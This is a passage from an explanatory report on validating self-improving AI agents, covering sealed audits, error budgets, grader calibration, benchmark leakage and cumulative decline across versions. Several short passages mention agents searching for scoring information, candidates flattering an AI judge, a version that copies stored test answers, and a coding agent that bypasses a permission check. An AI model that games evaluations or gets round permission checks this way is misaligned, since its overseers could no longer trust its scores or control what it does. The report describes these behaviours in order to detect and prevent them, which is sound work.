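The remedy is a reporting sample, a batch that stays sealed until after the decision. The team fixes its size in advance, runs both versions on it and publishes the difference, whatever it is. If the two versions get different results on 12 percent of items, as A and B did in the earlier example, about 4,600 items give a 95 percent interval of plus or minus one point for the difference. A team can often collect these items from real use after release, when there is less hurry.

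Some claims don't need a separate reporting sample. Lonkar's method, for example, calculates a lower bound on the gain of every candidate it audits. With an overall error budget of 5 percent, all the bounds hold at once with 95 percent confidence, so they remain valid whichever candidate the team chooses to report. The team could therefore publish "at least two points better" from the audit alone, but it would still need a reporting sample to publish an estimate such as "four points better".

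Neither sample corrects for testing on the wrong population. To account for this, Lu subtracts an allowance, fixed before the test, for how far the gain on test items may exceed the gain in real use. If the audit supports a gain of at least three points and the allowance is two, the team can claim a gain of at least one. The audit data cannot show whether two points was enough, so the allowance needs separate evidence.

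### A study that kept its stages apart

*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) illustrates the whole sequence. The study concerns how to choose training settings for a classifier that will be used on data from an unfamiliar source, such as wildlife photographs from a camera in a new location. The usual method picks the settings that do best on held-back examples from the familiar sources. An alternative leaves out each familiar source in turn, trains on the others and favours settings that do well on the source left out. This seems closer to the real problem, so one might expect it to choose better settings.

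| Stage | Datasets | What the results were allowed to influence |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | PACS (images) and product reviews | A revised formula, then the plan for the next stage |
| Development | VLCS and Office-Home (images) | The design of one new selection rule |
| Confirmation | TerraIncognita and SVIRO (images) | Only the verdict on that rule |
| Diagnostics | All four later image datasets | Ideas for future work |

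In the preliminary stage, the first version of the alternative lowered accuracy on the unfamiliar source by 0.12 points on PACS and 0.34 on the reviews. After seeing this, Zaveri tried a different weighting. The new weighting raised accuracy by 0.31 points on PACS, although it did better in only four of ten repetitions, and lowered it by 0.41 on the reviews. A paper that reported only the new weighting on PACS would have shown a positive result.

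For the development stage, Zaveri calculated how each of 64 settings performed on every unfamiliar source in two new datasets, and openly used those results to design a rule. The rule keeps the 16 settings that score best by the usual method, then picks the one with the highest average on left-out sources after a penalty for uneven performance across sources. Zaveri froze this rule before training or testing anything on the two confirmation datasets.

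The frozen rule beat the usual method by 0.097 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.685 to +0.960. It did better on five unfamiliar sources and worse on nine. The average is still positive because it weights the two datasets equally, and the rule gained 0.444 points on TerraIncognita, which has four sources, but lost 0.251 on SVIRO, which has ten.

Zaveri points out that this doesn't show the methods are equally good, because the interval allows a gain of almost a point or a loss of more than half a point. But it does show why the confirmation stage was useful. In all 14 cases the rule had found settings that scored better on its own criterion, and without new datasets this could have been mistaken for success. Zaveri trained each chosen setting five times but counted 14 sources rather than 70 results, because retraining on the same data doesn't create another unfamiliar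 source.

Afterwards, Zaveri compared the usual method with nine alternatives on all four image datasets and labelled the comparison exploratory. TerraIncognita and SVIRO had become development data. They can suggest a better rule, but confirming it would take datasets that nobody had used to find it. Zaveri documented the order of the stages but did not register the plan publicly, so readers have to trust that record.

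### Fresh audits with a check on the grader

Lonkar's Evidence-Governed Evolution turns fresh audits into a rule for agents that propose changes to themselves. It assumes every audit meets the independence condition, with the candidate and its comparator fixed before anyone draws the audit's items. Under this assumption, the candidate's design may depend on earlier audits in any way.

Fresh items don't remove the risk of testing many times, so the method sets an error budget $\alpha$ for the whole sequence of candidates. For candidate $j$ and each of $R$ metrics, the audit may be wrong with probability

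$$e_j = \frac{3\alpha}{\pi^2 j^2 R}.$$

A separate test of the grader gets the same allowance. Since $1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots = \pi^2/6$, the allowances never total more than $\alpha$, however many candidates there are. The count $j$ includes rejected candidates and never restarts. With one metric and a 5 percent budget, each allowance is 1.5 percent for candidate 1 and 0.015 percent for candidate 10.

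The grader needs its own test because an update may change how the grader behaves. If a language model judges the answers, a new version could score higher just by writing in a style the judge rates highly. Lonkar therefore uses a trusted reference grader, such as careful human marking, on a separate calibration sample. Both graders score both versions on this sample, and the team measures how much larger the new version's advantage is under the everyday grader than under the reference grader.

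Let $\bar{d}$ be the average gain on $n$ audit items according to the everyday grader, and $\bar{w}$ the average excess on $m$ calibration items. Scores run from 0 to 1. The lower bound on the true gain is

$$L = \bar{d} - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/e_j)}{n}} - \bar{w} - \sqrt{\frac{8\ln(1/e_j)}{m}}.$$

The team accepts the candidate if $L$ reaches the required gain. The constant is four times larger for calibration because it grows with the square of the range, and the excess has twice the range of the gain. The excess is a difference between two differences, so it can range from −2 to 2.

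To plan the sample sizes, suppose the true gain exceeds the required one by $g$. The rule subtracts both square roots, and bad luck in the two samples can lower the estimate by about as much again. The candidate passes reliably if twice the sum of the square roots is no more than $g$. Giving half of $g$ to each sample leads to

$$n \ge \frac{8\ln(1/e_j)}{(g/2)^2}, \qquad m \ge \frac{32\ln(1/e_j)}{(g/2)^2}.$$

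With one metric, a 5 percent budget and a true gain 0.1 above the required one, the numbers are:

| Candidate | Allowance for each sample | Audit items | Calibration items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 13,400 | 53,600 |
| 10 | 0.015% | 28,100 | 112,500 |
| 100 | 0.00015% | 42,900 | 171,500 |

The sizes grow slowly because they depend on the logarithm of the allowance. But every candidate needs new items, and the first ten candidates together need about 1.15 million. Giving the audit 39 percent of $g$ and calibration the rest, instead of splitting it evenly, would reduce the total for candidate 1 from about 67,000 items to 58,000.

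With these formulas, the team could save even more grading by using the reference grader for the audit instead of calibrating an everyday grader for each candidate. The reference grader already has to score both versions on 53,600 calibration items. Using it for the audit would remove the need for calibration, and the same kind of bound with the same total error allowance would require only about 2,800 items for candidate 1 and about 6,500 for candidate 10.

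Calibration could still be worthwhile if one calibration sample served many candidates, but Lonkar warns that this needs a separate argument because each update may change the grader's bias. It could also be worthwhile if the two graders nearly always agreed and the team used a bound that took advantage of this. The formula's bounds assume the worst possible spread of scores, and Lonkar mentions bounds that use the actual spread as a possible replacement.

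The supporting experiment is a simulation without a real agent. In each of 3,000 simulated campaigns, the rule judged ten candidates and required a gain of 0.05. Harmful candidates lowered true performance by 0.10, but appeared to raise it by 0.15 when the everyday grader overrated every candidate by 0.25. A rule without calibration accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 campaigns, while the calibrated rule accepted none.

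Lonkar also simulated a calibration sample from the wrong population, in which the grader's bias appeared to be only 0.05. Harmful candidates then seemed to gain 0.10 after correction, and the calibrated rule accepted at least one of them in each of the 3,000 campaigns. These results follow directly from the chosen numbers. They are a useful warning about biased graders, but they don't show how biased real graders are or whether the method is practical.

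### What caution can cost

The DS-1000 experiment by Cai and colleagues applied a strict validation rule to a small sample. They kept the language model, GPT-5.4 mini, fixed and generated 288 changes to the Python code around it. They worked in four separate settings, each with 48 validation tasks and 56 audit tasks. A change passed validation only if the data supported two claims at once: that the tasks it newly solved made up at least 5 percent of all tasks, and that it lost no more than half of the tasks the current agent already solved.

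Only two of the 288 changes passed. Yet when the researchers ran every change three times on the audit tasks, the estimates for 95 met similar targets. Many of those 95 may have met them by chance, since the comparison didn't allow for error in the estimates. But at least one rejected change seems to have been a large improvement.

That change had fixed seven of its 48 validation tasks, or 14.6 percent, but the rule required a lower confidence bound of 5 percent, and the bound was only 3.8 percent. It was low because the rule divided a 5 percent error budget among 12 confidence intervals, three for each of four changes tested together. By the same formula, the change would have needed nine fixes to pass. The rule thus rejected a change that raised the success rate on the audit tasks from 33 percent (56 of 168 runs) to 53 percent (89 of 168).

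An ordinary one-sided bound at the 5 percent level would have been about 7 percent, enough to meet this target, but applying such a lenient rule to 288 changes would let through more bad ones. More data would have been better, because with the same share of fixes on 96 tasks, the change would have passed under the strict bound as well.

The researchers found this change by looking for candidates whose first audit results had cleared the targets with a margin for error. They reran the three that qualified on the same tasks, and only this one cleared the targets again. The other two still had estimated gains of 11 and 14 points on the failed tasks, counted as a share of all tasks, so they may well be improvements, but their lower bounds had dropped below 5 percent. A team that had published the first results for all three would have claimed too much. The repeat runs partly served as a reporting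 sample.

They did only part of it because the tasks were the same. Rerunning an agent averages out luck in its answers, but not in which tasks the researchers sampled. Lu likewise points out that fresh random runs don't undo overfitting to a reused benchmark. The evidence for the rejected change therefore applies to those 56 audit tasks, and the study doesn't establish how much the change would help on other problems.

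### Simulated test cases

Fresh data is much easier to produce if a program can generate realistic test cases with known answers. Sun and colleagues use this idea to test AI analysts, which are agents that analyse study data and make a decision. In one example, the agent decides whether a drug product delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as a reference product. Their validator simulates studies of products that are not equivalent, so nobody has to mark the answers because every claim of equivalence is a mistake.

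The validator freezes each proposed version and then simulates new studies in a range of scenarios, such as one with 36 volunteers, of whom 10 percent drop out. It counts the false claims and deploys the version only if an upper bound on its false-positive rate is at most 4.52 percent in every scenario. As in Lonkar's method, the error allowance shrinks with the square of the number of updates. The chance of ever deploying a version that exceeds 4.52 percent in a tested scenario is at most 0.5 percent, which keeps the false-positive rate of each later decision below 5 percent in those scenarios.

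Good versions should pass if the validator runs enough simulations. By the paper's formula, a version with a true false-positive rate of 3.5 percent has at least a 95 percent chance of passing if the validator simulates about 23,000 studies per scenario for the first update and 39,000 for the tenth, with up to 40 scenarios. Running that many is practical when the computer can test an agent's decision rules directly, as it could in these experiments. It would take far more computation if every simulated study needed a long series of calls to a language model.

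The validator can safely tell the builder whether a version passed, because the next version will face new data. In another example, an agent analyses experiments on a shopping app and decides whether to launch a new feature. A language model proposed checking the results every day, which raised the false-positive rate to 17 percent. After the validator rejected this, the model proposed launching early only if the evidence was very strong, and using an adjusted threshold on the last day. The final version in that run had a false-positive rate of 4.3 percent.

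Sun and colleagues compared their method, which uses newly simulated data, with a fixed benchmark of simulated studies, in 20 runs of ten updates each. In the drug example, the fixed benchmark let through a version with a false-positive rate above 5 percent in four of the 20 runs, while their method never did. In the shopping example, neither method let one through, and the final versions approved with the fixed benchmark were slightly better at detecting real effects.

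This is weak evidence that reuse caused the failures, because four runs against none could be chance. The paper also reports that the harmful versions in the drug example went wrong in scenarios that the fixed benchmark didn't include, so wider coverage may explain the difference better than fresh data does. The case for simulating new data rests mainly on the proof and on an extreme example, in which a version copies a sound method's decisions on every stored test case and claims an effect in every other study. That version would be useless but would still pass the fixed benchmark perfectly.

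Fresh simulations can still become predictable if the scenarios stay the same. The original scenarios in the drug example had 24, 36 or 48 volunteers. When the researchers drew scenarios at random instead, the validator rejected 12 updates that raised the error rate at other sample sizes. Four of those updates left the analysis unchanged at 24, 36 and 48 volunteers, so no amount of new data from the original scenarios would have exposed them.

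The guarantee also applies only to scenarios the simulator can produce. The researchers checked deployed versions in 690 other drug-study scenarios, and the estimated false-positive rate exceeded 5 percent in 24 of them, with a maximum of 5.8 percent. All 24 involved volunteers dropping out for reasons related to their results. The guarantee covers only false positives, so an agent that never claimed an effect would always pass. A claim that a new version is better therefore needs a separate test of performance.

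### Who holds the sealed data

A team can seal its own audit set, but outsiders then have to trust that nobody opened it early or ran the candidate twice. If an outside organization holds the set, it can run the frozen versions itself and publish every result. This helps keep the questions from the developers and makes a failed attempt harder to hide. The results can still leak information, though, and a developer whose own servers run the model can still see the questions.

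An access log lets the holder check later which batches a lineage has used, but it can't prevent a leak. It records file access and published scores, so it will miss a conversation between an evaluator and a developer. If agents can edit themselves, the log and the audit files should also be on machines the agents can't reach, because they may look for information about scoring, as agents at OpenAI did.

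Some benchmarks divide their evaluation data into sets with different levels of secrecy. ARC-AGI, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, is a series of puzzle tests in which a system must infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, had 1,000 public training tasks and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. Anyone could read the public set. The foundation used a semi-private set to test commercial models, so the model owners' servers received the puzzles but not the answers. It kept a private set for the final ranking of a Kaggle contest, where entries ran without internet access.

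The private tier protects the puzzles much better than the semi-private one, but its scores can still leak information. The first ARC-AGI had a private set of 100 tasks, which was used in four contests between 2020 and 2024. The organisers estimated that entrants had received about 10,000 scores on it. If the tasks had been yes-or-no questions, that would have been more than enough to recover all the answers. An ARC answer is a whole grid, so random guesses are almost never right and the majority-vote attack would fail. Entrants could still keep whichever changes raised their scores, and a set of 100 tasks is small enough for this selection to bias the results.

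FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, shows how a funder can weaken the independence of an outside group that holds test data. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, but most readers learned this only after OpenAI announced a record score on it in December 2024. In January 2025, Epoch AI explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned holdout of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

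The holdout withholds the solutions to 50 problems but not the problems themselves. A company that has the problems could pay mathematicians to solve them, or use them to decide which areas of mathematics to work on. The agreement covered training, but reading the other 250 solutions could also influence development in other ways. Comparing a model's scores on the holdout and the other 250 problems gives some check, but with only 50 problems in the holdout, the standard error of the difference can be nearly eight percentage points, so a moderate advantage from access to the solutions would be hard to detect. Other companies lacked OpenAI's access, so comparisons between companies were uneven even if OpenAI kept to the agreement.

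Another approach is to test a model on tasks published after its training data ends. LiveCodeBench, which began in 2024, collects programming contest problems along with their publication dates. One of DeepSeek's models did much worse on LeetCode problems published from September 2023 onward than on earlier ones, which suggests that the earlier problems were in its training data. The test problems don't need to be kept secret, and anyone can repeat the check with problems from new contests.

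Using tasks published after a model's training cutoff protects only against exposure through that training. An agent with web access may look up the solutions, and developers may train the model further after the stated cutoff. New questions may also repeat old ones, as some on Chatbot Arena did. If the training data ends in January, a team can still read problems published in March and use them to write the agent's instructions in April. Audit tasks therefore have to be newer than the frozen version of the whole system, including its prompts, code and memory.

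The safest dated questions are about events that haven't happened yet, because their answers can't have leaked. A team can freeze two versions of a forecasting agent today, record both sets of predictions and score them next month. This works only for forecasting, and the team has to wait for the results.

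## Comparing versions across a long chain of replacements

An agent that updates itself every day can go through hundreds of versions in a year. Even if each version passed a valid test against the one before, the latest may not be better than the first. It must be better if every replacement truly improved on its predecessor on the same metric and population, but many updates aren't meant to raise the score. A team that wants a cheaper or faster version may only check that the new version is no more than, say, one percentage point worse, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test. If version 1 answers 80 percent of questions correctly and each of ten replacements loses the permitted point, the last version answers 70 percent correctly, even though all ten test results were correct.

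Larger tests don't prevent this decline. Suppose the margin is one point, every candidate is half a point worse than the incumbent, and candidate and incumbent get different results on 12 percent of items. An ordinary non-inferiority test at the 5 percent level passes the candidate 12 percent of the time with 1,000 items, 42 percent with 10,000 and almost always with 100,000. Each pass is correct because half a point is within the margin, so larger tests let more of these candidates replace the incumbent, and performance declines faster.

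Comparing the last version directly with the first does reveal the problem, because ten losses of half a point add up to five points. If the two versions differ on a quarter of the items, the standard error with 1,000 new items is about 1.6 points, so a five-point loss is easy to see.

### Bio-creep in simulated medical software

Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software that a manufacturer keeps updating. Every policy they simulated tests candidates on newly collected patient data, so any decline has a cause other than the test-set reuse that Feng and colleagues later studied.

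The simulated software is scored on sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update is acceptable if it is at most five points worse than the previous version on each score and better on at least one. A developer can satisfy this rule at every step and still make the software worse. Suppose both scores start at 80 percent. The first update lowers sensitivity to 77.5 and raises specificity to 81.25. The second raises sensitivity to 78.75 and lowers specificity to 78.75. Both updates are acceptable, but together they lower each score by 1.25 points.

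One simple policy compares each candidate with the original version, and another compares it with the current version. Feng and colleagues also designed two policies that control errors over time. The stricter one requires a candidate to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. It tests the candidate against the oldest version first and stops at the first failure. A bad candidate can be approved only if it wrongly passes the test against the first version for which it is unacceptable, so the procedure doesn't have to divide its error allowance among the earlier versions.

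The allowances for successive candidates still add up. The strict policy limits the expected number of bad approvals to at most 0.2 in any 15 consecutive rounds. The more lenient policy allows more whenever a new version is confirmed to be clearly better than the previous benchmark.

The table gives sensitivity in three of the simulations, each averaged over 50 runs. In the first, the developer keeps proposing updates like the two above. In the second, the proposals improve for 15 rounds, then alternately worsen and improve for ten rounds at a time. In the third, every proposal is four points better than the current version on both scores.

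| Policy | Steady decline, final version | Ups and downs, final version | Large improvements, average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Compare with the current version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Compare with all approved versions, strict | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| Compare with all approved versions, lenient | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

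Each of the simple policies failed in one of the first two simulations. In the first, comparing updates with the current version let sensitivity fall by seven points. Comparing them with the original prevented most of that decline, but in the second simulation the original soon became too easy to beat. The policy then approved about 42 updates per run, including many that lost earlier gains.

The error-controlled policies did well in both, but they were slower to approve good updates. In the third simulation, their average sensitivity was one or two points lower than under the policy that compares each update with the current version. Bad approvals can also accumulate under the error-controlled policies, since an allowance of 0.2 per 15 rounds permits two or three over 200 rounds. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an automatic policy can't control errors indefinitely without giving up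 a lot of performance, and suggest a full expert review every couple of years.

These simulations show that bio-creep can happen, but they don't measure how often it does. The developer in the first simulation chose updates that would cause it. There has been little opportunity for it in real medical devices, at least through retraining. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined 416 AI devices on the US market up to mid-2023. Manufacturers had reported updates to 101 of them but retraining on new data for only six. Self-improving agents change much more often, so they have many more chances to get slightly worse.

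### Fixed references and bridge tests

Comparing every candidate with every earlier version takes more comparisons as the chain grows. Lonkar's Evidence-Governed Evolution, which uses fresh audits to test a single candidate, compares each candidate in a long chain with only two versions. The candidate must beat the incumbent on a main objective and score no more than a set tolerance below a fixed reference version on every protected capability, such as accuracy on older kinds of task. If the tolerance is two points and the test results are correct, no accepted version is more than two points below the reference on any protected capability, even after a thousand replacements.

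A team needs a new reference when the fixed one becomes too weak, as the original did in the second simulation, or stops running. If the team just uses the current version, the permitted loss starts again from that version's performance. Lonkar therefore requires a bridge test, which compares the proposed reference with the old one on fresh data and limits how much worse the new one may be.

Let $Q(A)$ be version $A$'s population performance on one protected capability. Call the successive references $A_0, A_1, \dots, A_K$, and let $\rho_k$ be the loss permitted when $A_{k+1}$ replaces $A_k$. The current version $A$ may be at most $\epsilon$ worse than the latest reference, $A_K$. Its difference from the original is

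$$Q(A) - Q(A_0) = \big[Q(A) - Q(A_K)\big] + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big[Q(A_{k+1}) - Q(A_k)\big].$$

The scores of all the intermediate references cancel. If all the tests are right, the first bracket is at least $-\epsilon$ and each of the others is at least $-\rho_k$, so

$$Q(A) - Q(A_0) \ge -\Big(\epsilon + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\rho_k\Big).$$

With a tolerance of two points, plus one point for each of three bridges, the current version can be at most five points below the original. Replacements between bridges don't add to this total. If each of thirty ordinary replacements had a one-point tolerance instead, the limit would be thirty points.

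The cancellation requires the same metric and the same population throughout, because $Q(A_1)$ must be the same number in both brackets. Suppose version 2 is one point worse than version 1 on the questions users asked in 2025, and version 3 is one point worse than version 2 on those from 2026. The total loss on the 2026 questions can still exceed the two points permitted. For example, versions 1, 2 and 3 might score 80, 70 and 69 percent on them. Nobody compared the first two versions on those questions, so neither test could reveal the loss of 11 points.

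Each bridge test also needs fresh items and has to share one error budget with all the candidate tests. Lonkar counts both kinds of test in a single sequence, so a bridge that follows 99 candidate tests gets the same tiny allowance as a hundredth candidate would. A team could instead set aside part of the budget for bridges at the start, since the proof only requires that the allowances add up to no more than the total.

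If the original version still runs, comparing it directly with the latest version is better than adding up the bridges between them. Ten bridges with a margin of error of 1.8 points each have a combined margin of 18 points. A direct comparison on 1,000 items has a margin of about 2.6 points if the two versions differ on a quarter of the items. In the forest-data experiment with REUSE, a direct comparison also certified a much larger gain than adding up the bounds for each promotion did.

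The bound covers only the capabilities the team chose to protect. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent might save a workaround that bypasses a permission check, score well because of it, and reuse it in later tasks. The main score would rise throughout. Comparison with a fixed reference would reveal this only if respect for permissions were one of the protected metrics. The paper treats it as an open question whether a system's existing protections survive a long series of different updates.

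### When the old test favors one version

A direct comparison can still be unfair if the test data influenced one of the versions. Suppose the current version, A, has a true accuracy of 80 percent, and a separately built candidate, B, has 81 percent. The team compares them on an old set of 1,000 questions.

If the team picked A from 50 equally good variants because it scored best on this set, A's score is inflated. With the correlation of 0.61 used earlier, the expected inflation is about 1.8 points. B's score is not inflated, so on average B appears 0.8 points worse than A even though it is one point better. If B descends from A, it may keep some of the features that happened to suit these questions, which would make the bias smaller.

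The bias favors B instead if B's builders have studied the set. Suppose they fixed 30 failures in ways that work only for those questions. B's expected score then rises by three points, with no benefit to users.

| History of the 1,000 questions | A's expected score | B's expected score | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to both versions | 80.0% | 81.0% | +1.0 |
| Used to select A | 81.8% | 81.0% | −0.8 |
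| Used to tune B | 80.0% | 84.0% | +4.0 |
| Used for both | 81.8% | 84.0% | +2.2 |

The two biases partly cancel in the last row, but a real team wouldn't know the size of either bias and so couldn't correct for them. Pairing the results item by item reduces random error but leaves the bias unchanged.

The remedy is to freeze both versions and run them on a new sample. If the sample meets the independence condition for both versions, each score is unbiased, and so is the difference between them. How the team chose A no longer matters, because A's luck on the old questions doesn't carry over to the new ones.

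The sample must be new to both lineages, and the way the team collects it must not depend on how either version performs. A common mistake is to build the new test from the failures of the incumbent, A, such as answers that users complained about. A fails every question in such a test, so B can only do as well or better. In the first example of versions A and B, the test would count the 70 questions that B gained and miss the 50 it lost.

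In medicine, the incumbent can also influence the answers. Feng and colleagues discuss a blood test for cancer that is judged against doctors' later diagnoses, but the test's results may affect how doctors and patients behave. If doctors more thoroughly investigate the patients whom the incumbent flags, they will find more of the cancers it detected and may miss cancers that only the candidate would have detected. Using new patients doesn't remove this bias. Doctors would have to investigate patients in the same way whatever the incumbent's result.

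### Keeping the old version runnable

A new sample is useful for comparing versions only if the team can still run the old version on it. A stored score doesn't help, because the new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones. Stored answers help a little more, because the team can mark them again if the grader has changed, but they don't cover the new questions.

Keeping an old version of an agent means keeping much more than its prompt. Lonkar lists what a team needs to restore an earlier version, including the configuration, tool versions, routing settings and a compatible form of the agent's memory. The list is meant for undoing a bad update, but saving these items also makes a later comparison possible. If the language model runs on another company's servers, the team can still lose the old version even after saving everything on the list.

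*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) shows how quickly this can happen. In September 2025, Facchini tested four language models for bias in investment decisions. Each model read the same startup pitch 5,400 times and decided each time whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name and university changed, to signal gender, origin and whether the university was elite. A year later, Facchini tried to repeat the audit.

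| Model audited in September 2025 | What had happened by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Still available under the same dated name |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down in June 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, through Together AI | Together AI withdrew it from the service used for the audit in May 2026 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it in May 2026 |

So three of the four models could not be audited again by the original route. Anyone with enough hardware can still run one of them, V3.1, because DeepSeek published its weights, though a different setup may produce slightly different answers.

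GPT-4.1 was still available, but its results had changed. It gave founders from elite universities larger investments than other founders in both years, but the difference in 2026 was about four fifths of its original size. The saved prompts were byte-for-byte identical, so they didn't cause the change. Facchini suspects a change in how OpenAI ran the model, but couldn't confirm this, and the 2025 audit did not record which model the server reported using. One surviving model is too little evidence to estimate how fast audits generally go out of date.

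A model name can also keep working after the provider has switched it to a different model. From October 8, 2026, Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google documented the change, but a team that missed the notice could have compared its candidate with the wrong predecessor. Facchini therefore recommends that every response identify the exact model version that produced it.

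Providers set notice periods of zero to six months for changing or retiring models, and failed to meet them in both cases that Facchini could check. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, so a provider can retire a model while its audit is still legally valid. A team that relies on hosted models should run a bridge test as soon as a successor is available, since the old model may be unavailable by the time the team needs it.

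If the predecessor is no longer available, a team can sometimes compare a new version with it indirectly, provided the team has kept an open-weight model on its own machines and run it in every audit. If version A beat this model by 10 points in 2025 and version D beats it by 14 in 2026, D is probably better than A. Estimating the gain at four points assumes that the change in questions would have affected A and the open-weight model equally. This is a weaker assumption than that both years' questions are equally difficult, but it can also be wrong, and nobody can check it once A is unavailable.

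### Unseen data can still be out of date

A sealed batch of questions stays independent of later versions but can become outdated. Suppose a team seals 1,000 questions about tax in 2026 and opens them in 2029. No version has been exposed to them, so they give an unbiased estimate of performance on questions like those of 2026. But users in 2029 may ask about different rules, and some of the stored answers may no longer be correct.

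| | Resembles current tasks | No longer resembles current tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen by the lineage | Tests a claim about today's users | Tests a claim about past users |
| Already used by the lineage | Helps with development | Checks whether old cases still work |

Unseen but outdated data is the easiest case to misread, because it passes every check on who had access to it. It can still be useful, since the cumulative bound requires an unchanged population and an old sealed batch is one of the few ways to compare the first and tenth versions on the population the first was built for. A claim about current users requires running both versions on a new sample. If the old and new samples give different results, the team should report both, because they describe different populations.

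The X-ray experiment by Wu and colleagues shows how much such answers can differ. They trained models to detect a collapsed lung, using images from one of three American hospitals, then retrained each model on 5,000 images from another. Retraining raised AUC at the new hospital in all six combinations, by 0.075 on average, but lowered it at the original hospital by an average of 0.176. In one case, AUC rose from 0.782 to 0.850 at the new hospital and fell from 0.878 to 0.610 at the original one. The models had not been trained on either hospital's test images. Whether the update improved the model therefore depends on which hospital's patients are used to judge it. Wu and colleagues retrained only on the new hospital's images, and including some of the old ones would probably have reduced the decline at the original hospital.

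Populations can also change back and forth. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the candidate's performance rose as the incumbent's fell, and then the pattern reversed. The candidate was worse on average but better at certain times. The strict policy sometimes approved it during a good phase, and average sensitivity over the run was 68.7 percent, compared with 71.2 percent without any updates. An accurate comparison on fresh data from a single month can therefore be a poor guide to performance over the year.

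Graders also go out of date, as when a language model that marks answers is retired or updated, or doctors change how they define a disease. If a new grader gives every version two points more than the old one did, a candidate marked by the new grader will appear two points better than an equally good incumbent marked by the old one. The team should re-mark both versions' answers with the same grader, which makes the comparison consistent, although that grader may still be wrong.

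An expiry date alone isn't enough, because a model may change the day after its audit. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes attaching to each test result the exact configuration tested, an expiry date and a list of the parts the result depends on. When a part changes, only the results that depend on it lapse. For example, if a company raises the limit on refunds that its agent may approve, it has to repeat its tests of refund decisions but perhaps not its tests of language quality. Nobody has yet tested whether this method leads to better decisions. It also requires the company to know what each result depends on and to find out when a provider changes something.

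### What US and EU rules require

The FDA, which regulates medical software in the United States, lets manufacturers of AI devices get a set of future updates approved in advance. Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), says that a plan for these updates should describe the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely effects. After approving the plan, the FDA doesn't review each update separately. The guidance is not legally binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its approved plan can break the law.

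In the December 2024 edition, the FDA recommends that manufacturers compare each modified device with both the original device and the last modified version, and assess the cumulative effect of all the planned changes. One of its examples is a hospital monitor that warns of dangerous changes in a patient's condition. An update may reduce false alarms only if sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. Because the comparison is always with the original, small losses of sensitivity over repeated updates can't add up to more than that margin.

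The two comparisons prevent a device from falling far below the original, but they may not protect later gains. Suppose both comparisons allow a loss of one percentage point, and sensitivity rises from 80 to 90 percent over several updates. The next ten updates could each lose a point, returning sensitivity to 80 percent. Each would pass both comparisons because it would be within a point of its predecessor and no worse than the original. Comparing each update with the best version so far, or with all approved versions, would prevent this.

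The FDA also recommends keeping test data away from the people developing the device. If a manufacturer plans to use the same test data several times, the FDA asks how the manufacturer will stop developers from learning "substantial information about the test data set". The FDA doesn't set a maximum number of uses or require a particular method, so a manufacturer could propose fresh samples or one of the methods that limit feedback. Manufacturers should also explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that results reflect current patients and medical practice.

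If an update fails its test, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. The manufacturer may test again if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. The FDA also asks whether there are criteria for returning devices to an earlier version. Returning them would require keeping that version in working order.

US law adds another kind of fixed reference. Manufacturers bring many devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has an approved update plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under that plan. Once the FDA has cleared a modified version in a later submission, manufacturers can compare other devices with that version. This clearance works somewhat like a bridge test, but substantial equivalence isn't measured as a number,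 so the permitted differences can't be added up into a limit for the whole chain.

The EU's AI Act distinguishes validation data from testing data by how they are used. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, validation data is used to evaluate a trained system and to tune its settings and learning process, while testing data is used to provide "an independent evaluation of the AI system". The full definition of testing data, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, adds that this evaluation confirms expected performance before the system goes on the market or into service. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, developers of high-risk systems that involve training models on data must use training, validation and testing data.

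The definition depends on how a company uses the data, so a test set becomes validation data for a later version if its results helped to tune that version. But the definition doesn't specify what makes an evaluation independent, how often a company may reuse testing data or when that data becomes too old. It also doesn't require a comparison with an earlier version, so a system could perform as expected and still be worse than the one it replaced.
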